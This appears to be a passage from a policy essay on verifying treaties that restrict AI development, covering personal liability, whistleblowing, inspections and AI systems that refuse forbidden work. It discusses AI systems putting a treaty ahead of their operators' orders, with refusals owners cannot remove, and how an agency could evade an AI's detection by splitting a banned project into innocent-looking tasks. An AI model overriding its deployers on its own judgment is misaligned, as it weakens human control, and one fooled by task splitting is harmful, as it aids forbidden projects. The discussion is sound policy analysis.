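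The AI would also have to recognise a violation. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether an AI system can judge the legality of its own actions. An agency could make this harder by dividing a forbidden project into small programming tasks that each look innocent, much as Biopreparat divided work among its staff. Treaty rules also change, so developers would have to train the system to accept genuine amendments and ignore fake ones. A false alarm from an AI in a military laboratory could cause a diplomatic crisis, and governments may not want systems that put a treaty ahead of their orders.

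Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that the law should treat the actions of AI agents as acts of the state that deploys them. Otherwise, a government might try to blame forbidden research on a machine that nobody had told to do it, which could be even easier than blaming a disobedient general.

### What could start now

| Measure | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | Criminal laws under the chemical weapons treaty | Similar laws for AI, and prosecutors willing to use them on officials |
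| Whistleblowing | Rewards for reporting financial crime, and asylum | Secrecy laws that allow reports about classified work |
| Interviews | Inspectors' right to question staff at chemical sites | Access to intelligence and military staff, and reliable lie detection |
| Signed statements | Certified company accounts | An outsider to choose who signs |
| Short-notice inspections | A right under the chemical weapons treaty that nobody has used | Ways to check military computers without exposing other secrets |
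| Leader's order | Schlesinger's memorandum | Only a leader willing to issue one |
| AI that refuses | Models trained to follow a company's rules | Refusals that the owner of a model cannot remove |

Scher thinks that whistleblower programs, interviews and signed statements would be straightforward to introduce, while methods for checking what chips are doing still need a lot of research. But the simpler measures require new laws and political will, and security agencies are well placed to argue against them.

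Combining several of these measures should help, but perhaps less than one might expect. If four measures each had a one-in-five chance of exposing a program and worked independently, together they would have a 59 percent chance. But whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements all depend on somebody being willing to tell the truth, so ten loyal officials could defeat all three. A leader facing such a group would learn more from purchase records, electricity bills and unannounced visits by people who don't work for the agency.
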